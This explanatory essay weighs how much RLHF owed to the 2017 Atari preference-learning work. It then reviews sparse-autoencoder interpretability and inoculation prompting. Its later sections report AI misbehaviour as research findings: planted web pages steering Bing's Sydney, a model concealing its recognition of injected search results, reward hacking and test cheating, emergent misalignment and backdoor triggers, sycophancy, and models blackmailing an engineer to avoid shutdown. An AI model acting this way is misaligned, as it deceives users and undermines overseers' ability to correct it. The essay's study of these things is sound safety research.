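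As *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* records, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME. This is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people, together with answers from models that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, had RLHF with PPO. (This is the DaVinci003 that LIMA competed with.)

FeedME uses human labellers' ratings to decide which answers the model learns to imitate, but it has no reward model and no reinforcement learning, the two parts that connect RLHF to the Atari experiments. People who credited text-davinci-002's good behaviour to the Atari line of work were therefore crediting it with the results of a simpler method. They made this mistake within months, even though they could use the model themselves, because they knew what OpenAI had recently published and assumed the model had been trained that way.

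Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 provides more evidence about RLHF's effect but does not cleanly isolate it, since OpenAI warned that even models trained by the same method might have used different data. Christiano wrote in early 2023 that the side-by-side comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest effect. His view carries some weight because he had more reason than most to promote RLHF. Others objected that average scores on ordinary tasks reveal little about how a model behaves when users try to make it misbehave.

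### Adding abilities or drawing them out

The mathematics of the KL penalty helps to explain why both descriptions of RLHF sound right. Training multiplies probabilities that the original model already assigned, and in that sense it only draws out. But the multiplier can be enormous. For two answers A and B, with ρ again for the original model's probabilities and π for those of the best possible trained model,

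π(A)/π(B) = ρ(A)/ρ(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

With β at 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by e^10, or about 22,000. An answer that was 22,000 times rarer than its rival before RLHF therefore becomes equally common. A user who saw only the finished model would reasonably call that a new ability.

In practice, training also has to sample a good answer before it can reinforce it. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million texts in a training run. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance per sample would almost certainly never appear in such a run. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining to make good answers likely enough to be sampled.

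Since 2025, researchers have argued about this mostly in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers without a reward model. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt on each of two problems, and reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90% on the first and lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt, the average rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the base model has a 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, chance of solving each problem, while the trained model will almost certainly solve the first but never the second. This hypothetical example shows how training can make a model much more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve.

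Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Across several model families, the trained versions did better when allowed few attempts, but the base models overtook them when allowed many. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave random rewards to a Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Llama and OLMo models did not benefit in the same way.

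On the other side, *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model outperformed its starting model even when both had many attempts, and it solved some problems that the starting model failed every time. The training kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference copy with a more recent version of the model. This lets the multiplications compound, so the model can move further from where it began than it could with a single fixed copy.

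The two views are more compatible than they sound, since a short training run may sharpen existing abilities and a long one may build on them. The model's purpose also matters. A base model that finds a good answer once in 200 attempts is little help to someone who needs one answer, unless there is an easy way to tell which attempt succeeded. All this work used automatic checks on problems with right answers, so it bears only indirectly on training a chatbot to be helpful or tactful, where human preferences are the only measure available.

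### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

So what share of the success was pretraining? There may be no single answer, even with perfect data, because pretraining and preference training need each other. Here is an illustration with invented scores for a chatbot's usefulness:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Preference training alone | 2 |
| Pretraining alone | 30 |
| Both | 80 |

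Removing preference training from the finished chatbot lowers its score from 80 to 30, so preference training seems to account for 50 points. Removing pretraining instead lowers the score from 80 to 2, so pretraining seems to account for 78. Both subtractions are correct, but the two credits add up to 128 points, more than the chatbot's total score of 80.

Adding each kind of training separately to an untrained network has the opposite problem. Preference training adds 2 points and pretraining adds 30, which leaves 48 of the 80 points unattributed. Those 48 points appear only when both kinds of training are present, so subtracting each kind from the finished chatbot counts them twice.

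The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. One averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could arrive:

| | Added first | Added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 2 | 50 | 26 |
| Pretraining | 30 | 78 | 54 |
| Sum | 32 | 128 | 80 |

The Shapley values add up to 80 because they split the shared 48 points equally. An equal split is a fair way to divide a prize, but it is still a convention, so no experiment could show that preference training "really" contributed 26 points.

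The added-last figure answers the counterfactual question. Developers in 2022 already had GPT-3, so their gain from preference training was the difference it made to a pretrained model. It is therefore consistent to say that RLHF was worth 50 points and that it would have achieved almost nothing without pretraining. The Atari researchers can claim at most part of those 50 points, because preference training for language also needed the KL penalty and other components from elsewhere.

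Pretraining and RLHF strengthen each other, but supervised fine-tuning and RLHF partly produce the same improvements, so accounting for supervised fine-tuning reduces the credit due to RLHF. If RLHF raises a pretrained model's score from 30 to 80, but supervised fine-tuning alone would have raised it to 65, then RLHF adds 15 points instead of 50. If a well-written prompt would have raised it to 70, RLHF adds only 10. Much of the disagreement between InstructGPT's win rates and the results from LIMA and URIAL comes from which alternative RLHF is compared with, and from how strong base models had become by the time of the later papers.

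## Would RLHF have arrived without the Atari work?

If the Atari paper had never appeared, another group might have trained language models on human preferences a few months or years later. The paper's counterfactual contribution depends mostly on the length of that delay. Someone else would eventually have reached most results in machine learning, so it usually makes sense to measure a paper's contribution by the time it saved.

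An early result saves time only once people can use it. Let T₁ be the year in which a method became available, T₂ the year in which it would have become available without the work, and R the year in which everything else it needs was ready. The usable time gained is

G = max(T₂, R) − max(T₁, R)

where max means the later of the two years. Suppose other researchers would have produced the Atari result in 2020 instead of 2017. If language models had been good enough for preference training all along, the paper gained three years. If they became good enough only in 2019, as the abandoned LSTM prototype suggests, it gained one year, and if they became good enough only in 2021 it gained nothing. The formula is a little harsh on early work, because it assumes that a latecomer could apply the method at once. The OpenAI team took about two years to get from Atari to text, and presumably learned things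 on the way that a latecomer would also have had to learn.

### Preference learning before and beside the Atari paper

The argument that RLHF would have arrived anyway starts with the predecessors listed in the 2017 paper. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone developed in the late 2000s, a person watches an agent play Tetris and signals approval or disapproval of its moves. The software learns to predict the person's approval, and the agent picks the move with the highest predicted approval. This predictor is already a reward model, though the agent uses it to judge only the next move and doesn't plan for later approval.

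Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) trained an agent from rankings of outcomes, for problems where a numerical reward makes little sense. One of their examples was a simulated cancer treatment, where nobody can say how many points to deduct for a patient's death. In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had an agent present short runs of two policies from the same starting point and ask which was better, which is nearly the question the Atari contractors answered. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag came closest to the whole method. Their agent showed an expert a new behaviour to compare with the best so far, fitted a score to the answers, and searched for behaviour that would score higher.

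Christiano and his colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group. But the earlier systems were much smaller. Akrour's group worked with simple control problems and assumed that the score was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson's group tested their method on simulated answers.

Research on language was moving in the same direction. In 2016, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg were already studying how a translation system could learn from a user's judgement of its output, without being given a correct translation. In 2018, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected human judgements of 800 machine translations, trained a model to predict them, and used reinforcement learning to improve the translation system against those predictions. The system's score rose by more than one point on BLEU, the field's usual measure of overlap with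 a reference translation. Jaques and colleagues had used a KL penalty in work on melodies in 2016, and in 2019 they used one to train dialogue models on signs of user approval, such as positive sentiment in their messages and long conversations.

The closest parallel came in September 2019, when Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries and then trained a summariser against it with reinforcement learning (*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*). Ziegler and colleagues published their summarisation results about two weeks later.

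In the early 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that most scientific discoveries have several independent discoverers. When only one person is credited, he said, others were often working on the same problem and gave up when they saw the result in print. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases of multiple discovery, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with three or more. Their list includes only multiple discoveries, so it can't show how common they are. Merton's explanation for single discoveries is also hard to test, because rivals who gave up leave little trace.

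Böhm and colleagues published before Ziegler's team, so their paper is good evidence that somebody would have applied learned rewards to summaries in 2019 without that team. It is weaker evidence that this would have happened without the Atari paper, which had been public for two years and which anyone working on learned rewards could have read. The Heidelberg work from 2016 predates the Atari paper, but it was some way from using a trained reward model to steer a large language model.

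The parallel work also suggests that without the Atari paper, RLHF developers might well have asked people to score answers instead of choosing between them. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler compared five-point ratings with pairwise choices and found the ratings easier to learn from. Böhm and colleagues used ratings too.

### What the Atari team added

The 2017 paper claimed to have scaled human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which was worth showing because many researchers doubted it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a LessWrong post, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He had considered demonstrating the method with only synthetic feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback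 would be more convincing. On this account, the paper mattered more for showing that a small team could afford the human labour than for its algorithm.

Christiano regarded RLHF as a first step towards methods in which AI systems help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. He planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, a schedule that by his own estimate was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 with a similar plan and more conviction about language models, and in 2018 he started the larger team that produced the 2019 results. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. Ryan Lowe came to lead the effort to put the method into products, and that effort became InstructGPT. Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper with Christiano, took over Christiano's team in 2021.

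The same small group, with the same purpose, led the work from Atari to InstructGPT. The code has less continuity. Christiano says the language project needed significant new infrastructure, and the reinforcement learning algorithm was also different, so any software InstructGPT inherited probably dates from the language work.

Some of the same people worked on the Atari paper and later applied RLHF to language models, which shows how the method got there but makes the paper's contribution harder to isolate. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, and Irving already wanted to apply it to language when he arrived. If the Atari experiment had been cancelled, both would probably still have tried. Losing the paper would therefore have delayed RLHF less than losing the team, and people who credit "the Atari work" with RLHF often mean the team.

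R, the date at which language models were ready, may itself have depended on OpenAI's safety team. Amodei has since said that OpenAI scaled up its language models because the existing ones weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of. If so, some of the credit that a simple accounting gives to pretraining belongs to the people who wanted a better base for preference training. His colleague Chris Olah recalls a second motive, which was to forecast AI trends so that others would take the safety team seriously. Both recollections come from people who later founded a company on the results, and there were plenty of other reasons to scale up language models.

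### Christiano and Habryka on what RLHF changed

The fullest argument about this took place in the comments on Christiano's post in early 2023, a couple of months after ChatGPT's release. Some alignment researchers argued that RLHF had done harm by making AI more profitable and so speeding up a dangerous technology. Christiano replied that the effect on the industry was small because imitation learning, meaning supervised training on good examples, worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was baffled by this, since ChatGPT had just become an enormous success and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3.

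A researcher normally gains by making his past work look important, but here a modest estimate of its importance helped Christiano's defence. Habryka, who thought the work was harmful, argued that it had mattered a great deal.

**Would supervised training have been enough?** Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues alone. He attributed its success to anyone being able to talk to it directly and easily, and to the public not having noticed how far language models had come. He also noted that the underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3. Habryka answered that good dialogues would have been painful to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, especially over the kind of controversial remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail. Christiano disagreed about control, and said OpenAI had surely used supervised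 data as well. He added, "It's just that supervised fine-tuning is worse," which is in slight tension with his claim that good dialogues alone would have had a very similar effect.

InstructGPT's win rate over its supervised counterpart can't settle this because it is an average over ordinary requests. A third participant guessed that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care mostly about the bad ones. That seems right, so both men could be correct about the evidence each had in mind.

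In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and soon began insulting and threatening users. Habryka saw it as the missing test of what would have happened without RLHF. He believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method, and that the result was not a viable product.

Sydney provides very little evidence about how supervised training compares with RLHF. Habryka's account of its training rested on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen. Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Sydney also searched the web, and users deliberately planted pages for it to find. Another participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* observed that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither had RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Habryka accepted that poor data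 was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, it would still fail far worse than ChatGPT. Sydney does show that supervised training done under commercial pressure can go badly wrong, which is part of what Habryka was claiming.

Christiano was sure somebody would have built RLHF once it mattered commercially, and said he had never thought otherwise. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and done "this or something else equally good". Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman worked at the same company as Christiano and shared some of his concerns about safety. He wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations unconnected to Christiano's.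 Apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, he knew of no capabilities-focused laboratory that had set one up in the year and a half or more after GPT-3.

DeepMind is a partial counterexample. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences. But DeepMind researchers had co-written the Atari paper, so Sparrow fails Habryka's test of independence too. The academic groups at Heidelberg and Darmstadt, where Böhm worked, were much more independent, but neither man mentioned them. Those groups lacked a very large language model and a reason to sell it. Google had such a model, LaMDA, which it had trained without RLHF in early 2022.

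This evidence suggests that learned rewards for text would have appeared in the research literature at about the same time without OpenAI, but that a large company might have taken a year or two longer to build a chatbot on them, since companies outside the Atari lineage showed no sign of hurrying. Nobody can firmly support the estimate of a year or two. A good enough supervised chatbot could have made the delay matter less, or lengthened it by removing the incentive to use learned rewards.

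### Days, dollars and sums that exceed the total

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano objected that giving every contributing factor credit on this scale would produce an absurdly large total, because OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising success of transformers all affected how much money went into AI.

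Habryka then explained his estimate. He guessed that AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could easily vary by half from year to year, and that products accounted for about half of this variation. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. He thought this share was reasonable for the most successful AI product yet. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly. Measured against total investment, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano was probably happy to agree to that.

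He also withdrew part of his objection. What has to add up to 100% is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and effect sizes do not. If independent factors each push investment up or down by e₁, e₂ and so on, the standard deviation σ of the total satisfies

σ² = e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …

If the standard deviation is $100 billion, a factor worth $10 billion either way contributes 10² = 100 to a total variance of 100² = 10,000, so there can be a hundred such factors. Their effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation, without contradiction, because many of them cancel out in any given year. A long list of things that each "made a $10 billion difference" is therefore less absurd than it sounds.

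Another participant gave a simpler reason why credits can exceed the total. If two people found a company and neither would have done it alone, each one's counterfactual impact is the whole company, so their impacts add up to twice its value. Preference training and pretraining overlapped in the same way in the invented scores that needed Shapley's method. With rivals, the credits can instead fall short of the total. If Böhm's and Ziegler's teams would each have brought learned rewards to summarisation within a month of the other, removing either team changes almost nothing, and their counterfactual contributions add up to far less than the achievement. That doesn't make either team's work worthless. Counterfactual contribution measures what one project changed, which is useful to a funder, but it is a poor basis for awarding prizes.

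Christiano wanted to measure the effect in time, by asking how much investment had been brought forward and by how long. Their estimates were closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly into building general AI than most investment does, and he gave some weight to a race between Microsoft and Google.

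Christiano's guess for his own work was smaller still. He "wildly" guessed that his part in RLHF and early language model training from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are at least consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Those few days measure the effect of one man's work, over four years, on the arrival of powerful AI in general, not how much sooner RLHF arrived because of the Atari paper. A project could bring preference-trained chatbots forward by a year and powerful AI by only a few days, if chatbots are a small part of what powerful AI requires. Another commenter argued that work which others would have done anyway must be neutral. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to get things done sooner and in a different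 way. He also saw value in steering people away from a collection of hacks and towards a cleaner method, with a reward that developers can change. The preference for ratings in the parallel language work gives that second point some support.

### How the method of tracing can settle the answer

Any history of RLHF has to start somewhere, and two American studies from the 1960s show how much can depend on the starting point. Both examined what basic research, meaning research without a practical goal, contributes to useful technology. They traced finished technologies back to the research "events" that had made them possible, then sorted those events by type.

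The Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, which Sherwin and Isenson summarised in *Science* in 1967. The National Science Foundation paid for TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*), which the IIT Research Institute in Chicago completed in 1968.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 20 weapon systems | 5 innovations, including the video tape recorder and the contraceptive pill |
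| Period covered | About 20 years | About 50 years |
| Events found | About 700 | About 340 |
| Share from research without a practical goal | 0.3% | 70% |

The period covered explains a good part of the gap. TRACES found that research without a practical goal was most frequent 20 to 30 years before an innovation, so a search that goes back only 20 years will miss most of it. The two teams also chose different technologies and defined "basic" differently. Each sponsor got a result that suited it: the Department of Defense's study credited directed research, and the study for the main funder of basic science credited basic research. This could have happened without any dishonesty. Since both teams began with technologies that had succeeded, neither could say how much research of either kind had produced nothing useful.

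The apparent origin of RLHF also depends on where the history begins. In a history that begins in 2017, the Atari paper is the origin. In one that begins in 2008, the paper is a successful enlargement of TAMER and its successors, and in one that begins in 1952, everyone is using Bradley and Terry's formula. All three histories can be accurate, but none of them shows how long the next step would have taken if an earlier one had been missing, and adding more ancestors wouldn't show this either.

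Knowing the outcome also distorts people's sense of how likely it was. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how probable each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance. Those told that the British had won gave it about 57%, though he had asked them to judge from the account. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the result, but it still influenced their answers.

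This bias can favour either side in the argument over RLHF. Now that the method has worked, it can seem inevitable that somebody would have tried it, or obvious that the Atari paper would lead to ChatGPT. Christiano's memory of widespread scepticism before 2017 counts against inevitability, but he wrote it down in 2023, after the method had succeeded. Habryka recalled Christiano saying, before ChatGPT, that RLHF was unlikely to have so large an effect, but added that he might be misremembering.

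Documents from before the outcome are therefore better evidence than recollections. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written shortly after OpenAI published InstructGPT and before ChatGPT, describes InstructGPT as the culmination of a series of papers from 2017, 2019 and 2021 and predicts that it will be a big deal, so people did not invent the lineage after ChatGPT became famous. The post also suggests further research to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the human preference data. That experiment would have settled a good part of what Christiano and Habryka disputed a year later.

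## Do the other well-known success stories hold up?

RLHF is better documented than the other success stories, with papers at every step and one of its main developers arguing publicly about the credit. In one of the others, work on tiny networks in 2022 led to tools for reading the inner workings of Anthropic's Claude models. In another, researchers found in small experiments that asking a model to misbehave during training can stop the misbehaviour from spreading. The oldest of these concerns a speedboat in a video game and is told as an early warning of language models that cheat on programming tests.

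### From pentagons to the Golden Gate Bridge

A language model processes text using long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers want to identify concepts in these lists, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) studied a possible reason, called superposition, in networks small enough to examine completely. In superposition, a network can store more concepts, or features, than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

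For example, a network can represent five features in two dimensions by pointing their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activation extends along that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31, and replaces any negative result with zero. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Its two neighbours read cos 72° − 0.31, which rounds to zero, and the other two come out negative and are set to zero, so only the active feature has a nonzero reading.

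When two features that are not neighbours are active, each reads 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, while the feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The network misses both active features and outputs one that isn't active. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Language seems to meet this condition, since most sentences have nothing to do with most concepts.

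If large models store concepts this way, researchers need a tool that recovers the directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild another model's activations from a few features at a time. For an activation x, it computes a strength f for each feature and then adds up the feature directions d:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

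x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts w, b, c and d to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstructions and the second penalises using features. Suppose an activation is 5 units long. One feature pointing exactly along it reconstructs it with a penalty of 5λ. Two features at right angles, with strengths 3 and 4, reconstruct it equally well with a penalty of 7λ. Training therefore favours directions that match whatever the model often represents, and researchers hope these are concepts a person would recognise.

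In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team showed that a sparse autoencoder could find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer. Many people doubted that the method would work on a large model, but eight months later Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. They found a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Other features responded to security flaws in code and to deception, and the team could change the model's behaviour by changing a feature's strength.

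Scaling up required work that the one-layer experiment had not covered. The team ran experiments to learn how the number of features and the length of training should grow with the computing budget. They worked on the middle of the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and used another Claude model to grade how well about a thousand activations of a feature matched its supposed meaning. New problems also appeared at larger sizes. In the autoencoder with about 1 million features, roughly 2% were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the one with 34 million, 65% were dead, leaving fewer than 12 million live features. All three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was unexplained.

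The 2022 toy models gave researchers a reason to expect dictionary learning to work, though Templeton and colleagues describe the general technique as a standard method, and several other groups were already training sparse autoencoders on language models. Two contributors to the toy models also co-wrote the 2024 work: Olah, who suggested the original toy model, and Tristan Hume, who had brainstormed ways of undoing superposition. These links are good evidence that the 2024 work inherited ideas and skills from the toy models, but weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders would have come later without them.

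### A tool that finds features and loses to simpler methods

A method can find recognisable features without being useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

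*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reaches a similar result over many datasets. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. They also seemed promising for finding mislabelled data and spurious correlations, but simpler tools gave similar results. The paper lists favourable studies, such as one that used features to remove bias from a classifier, and notes that each looked closely at one example and that their comparisons varied in rigour. It also notes that few negative results had been published, so someone who surveyed the field in 2024 would have seen mostly successes, whatever the true record was.

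A newer objection is that the features may not be real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data with known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Nobody knows the true features in Claude, so this check is possible only in a toy setting. Synthetic data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, so 9% is not an estimate of the recovery rate in Claude. The result does show that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding the true features.

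Anthropic kept working on tools of this kind, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the first of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, to use them. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an autoencoder with about 3 million features and how the company used it. In one test, an automated auditor fed the model fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and gave the user a cheerful answer from memory. As it did so, a feature for ignoring prompt injections (instructions planted in a model's inputs) was active, along with one for "holding back one's true thoughts". The company concluded that the model had recognised the results as planted and treated its silence about them as a kind of concealment. It then found the same pattern in a number of training transcripts.

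This task is different from DeepMind's. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and here the investigators did not know beforehand what they were looking for. An autoencoder gives them a list of candidates, so it may still be useful for exploration even though it is worse than probes at detection.

But the card contains no comparison to establish this use. The investigators also had the model continue the transcript as a user or an outside analyst, which doesn't require an autoencoder, and the results largely supported the same conclusions. In 12 of 30 sampled analyses, the model wrote that the assistant's silence might be uncooperative or deceptive. The features could also mislead. One labelled "fraud/deception" was active in harmless role-play, and Anthropic could not tell whether the model considered the role-play deceptive or was just checking that it wasn't.

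In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again used autoencoder features as a practical tool, alongside newer methods. Their use in auditing a frontier model is therefore well documented at one company, but nobody has shown that it makes a model safer. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, written by researchers behind the 2025 comparison, sensibly distinguishes pursuing more ambitious versions of the idea, which is reasonable, from believing that current autoencoders work well.

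### How asking for bad behaviour can prevent it

Fine-tuning often teaches a model more than developers want. If the training answers contain code that cheats on tests, the model may learn both to program and to cheat. Inoculation prompting keeps these answers but adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the cheating. When developers then use the model without the instruction, it cheats less.

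The usual explanation is that training changes a model most where the model gives the training data a low probability. Suppose the training answer is in Spanish, and that choosing between English and Spanish is a single decision. Fine-tuning minimises −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to Spanish, and the push towards Spanish is proportional to 1 − p. With no instruction, p might be 0.01 and the push 0.99. After "You always speak in Spanish", p might be 0.95 and the push 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. Anything the instruction does not mention still has a low probability, so the model still learns it.

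In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capitals. Without inoculation, the model carried both habits over to unrelated questions. When the training prompts included an instruction to answer in Spanish, it almost never used Spanish afterwards. It still often used capitals, though less than it did without the instruction. (The smaller Qwen model didn't show this drop in capitals.) In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the instruction, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. With the instruction on the Spanish half only, it reliably answered in French.

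The more worrying case was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to express hostile views on other subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced the hostility in three datasets, while the model still learned the narrow task. One dataset contained only examples of odd tastes in art and music.

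Several controls support the explanation. An instruction of similar length and wording gave no protection if it did not mention the flaw in the code. For a backdoor, where the bad behaviour appears only after a secret trigger, the researchers mixed 6,000 insecure examples containing the trigger with 6,000 secure ones. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" protected the model without naming the trigger, but one that just called the model evil gave little protection. They also taught a Qwen model that a persona called Bob speaks Spanish. An inoculation that relied on such a made-up association worked only after the model had learned it.

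Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used smaller open models in four settings. In the programming setting, every training answer cheated by hard-coding the result of the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, presumably because the otherwise bad examples taught it to format code and follow instructions. In another setting, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings in the training data but tended to have low ones in the test data. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to this false pattern.

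They also proposed choosing the wording by trying each candidate on the untrained model and keeping the one that elicits the most bad behaviour. In four cases, the correlation between how much bad behaviour a prompt elicited and how well it protected the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed in the fifth case, a Qwen base model, because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions and no instruction made it cheat. The protection was also sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test of sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's wrong answer, one prompt told the model to behave as though the user's solution were right. Changing only the word "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the protection.

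### Production use came before the papers

Both papers appeared in October 2025, but they did not lead Anthropic to adopt the method, because it was already using it. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published the following month, Anthropic had used inoculation prompting on "a significant subset of our coding environments" since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. The environments included those most prone to reward hacking, and the prompts present hacking as acceptable there. The card cites both papers as descriptions of a method already in use.

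Unpublished experiments may well have come first. Two of Wichers's co-authors, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, work at Anthropic, so ideas could have passed in either direction well before publication. *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the work by Wichers and colleagues, mentions parallel efforts by several groups, which coordinated the release and took the name from Tan's group. If several groups had the idea at about the same time, it would probably have appeared almost as soon without any one of them.

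The published experiments also differ from Anthropic's use of the method. Wichers and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning for later, while Anthropic uses the method in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a model with permission to cheat may well cheat more during training. The method is meant to keep that cheating from making the model worse in other ways. Anthropic calls the approach effective and cites its own separate experiments on reward hacking, but the card gives no comparison between two production models that differ only in inoculation.

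This may not last, because heavy reinforcement learning could reinforce hacking so often that the model keeps doing it after the permission is removed, however carefully the prompt worded that permission. In Tan and colleagues' inoculated models, a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, which is a mild version of this problem. Adoption is documented from early 2025 to November of that year, and the evidence that the method works is good for supervised training but more limited for production.

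### Toy tasks on models that aren't toys

An experiment can be artificial in the system it uses, the task it sets, or both. The pentagon is artificial in both. Inoculation began with artificial tasks on real language models, such as having GPT-4.1 answer arithmetic questions in capitalised Spanish. It counts as toy work here because the tasks were artificial, but it relies on far fewer untested assumptions than work on an Atari game does.

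Closeness to the target probably did help. The method depends on a model that understands requests, which is why choosing prompts by what they elicited failed on the Qwen base model. Nobody could have discovered it with the 2017 Atari agents, which did not process language. It also needs no new software, since a developer just adds a sentence to the training data, whereas going from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet took a team eight months. One of the inventors expresses surprise in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* that such simple prompts worked.

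Still, this explanation is drawn from a success, and testing it requires cases where researchers used realistic models and got nowhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) complicates it further. The researchers experimented directly on Claude models to try to prevent behaviour such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, and Anthropic now uses methods from this work in production. They first kept the training data as close to the problem as possible, fine-tuning a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined similar temptations. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

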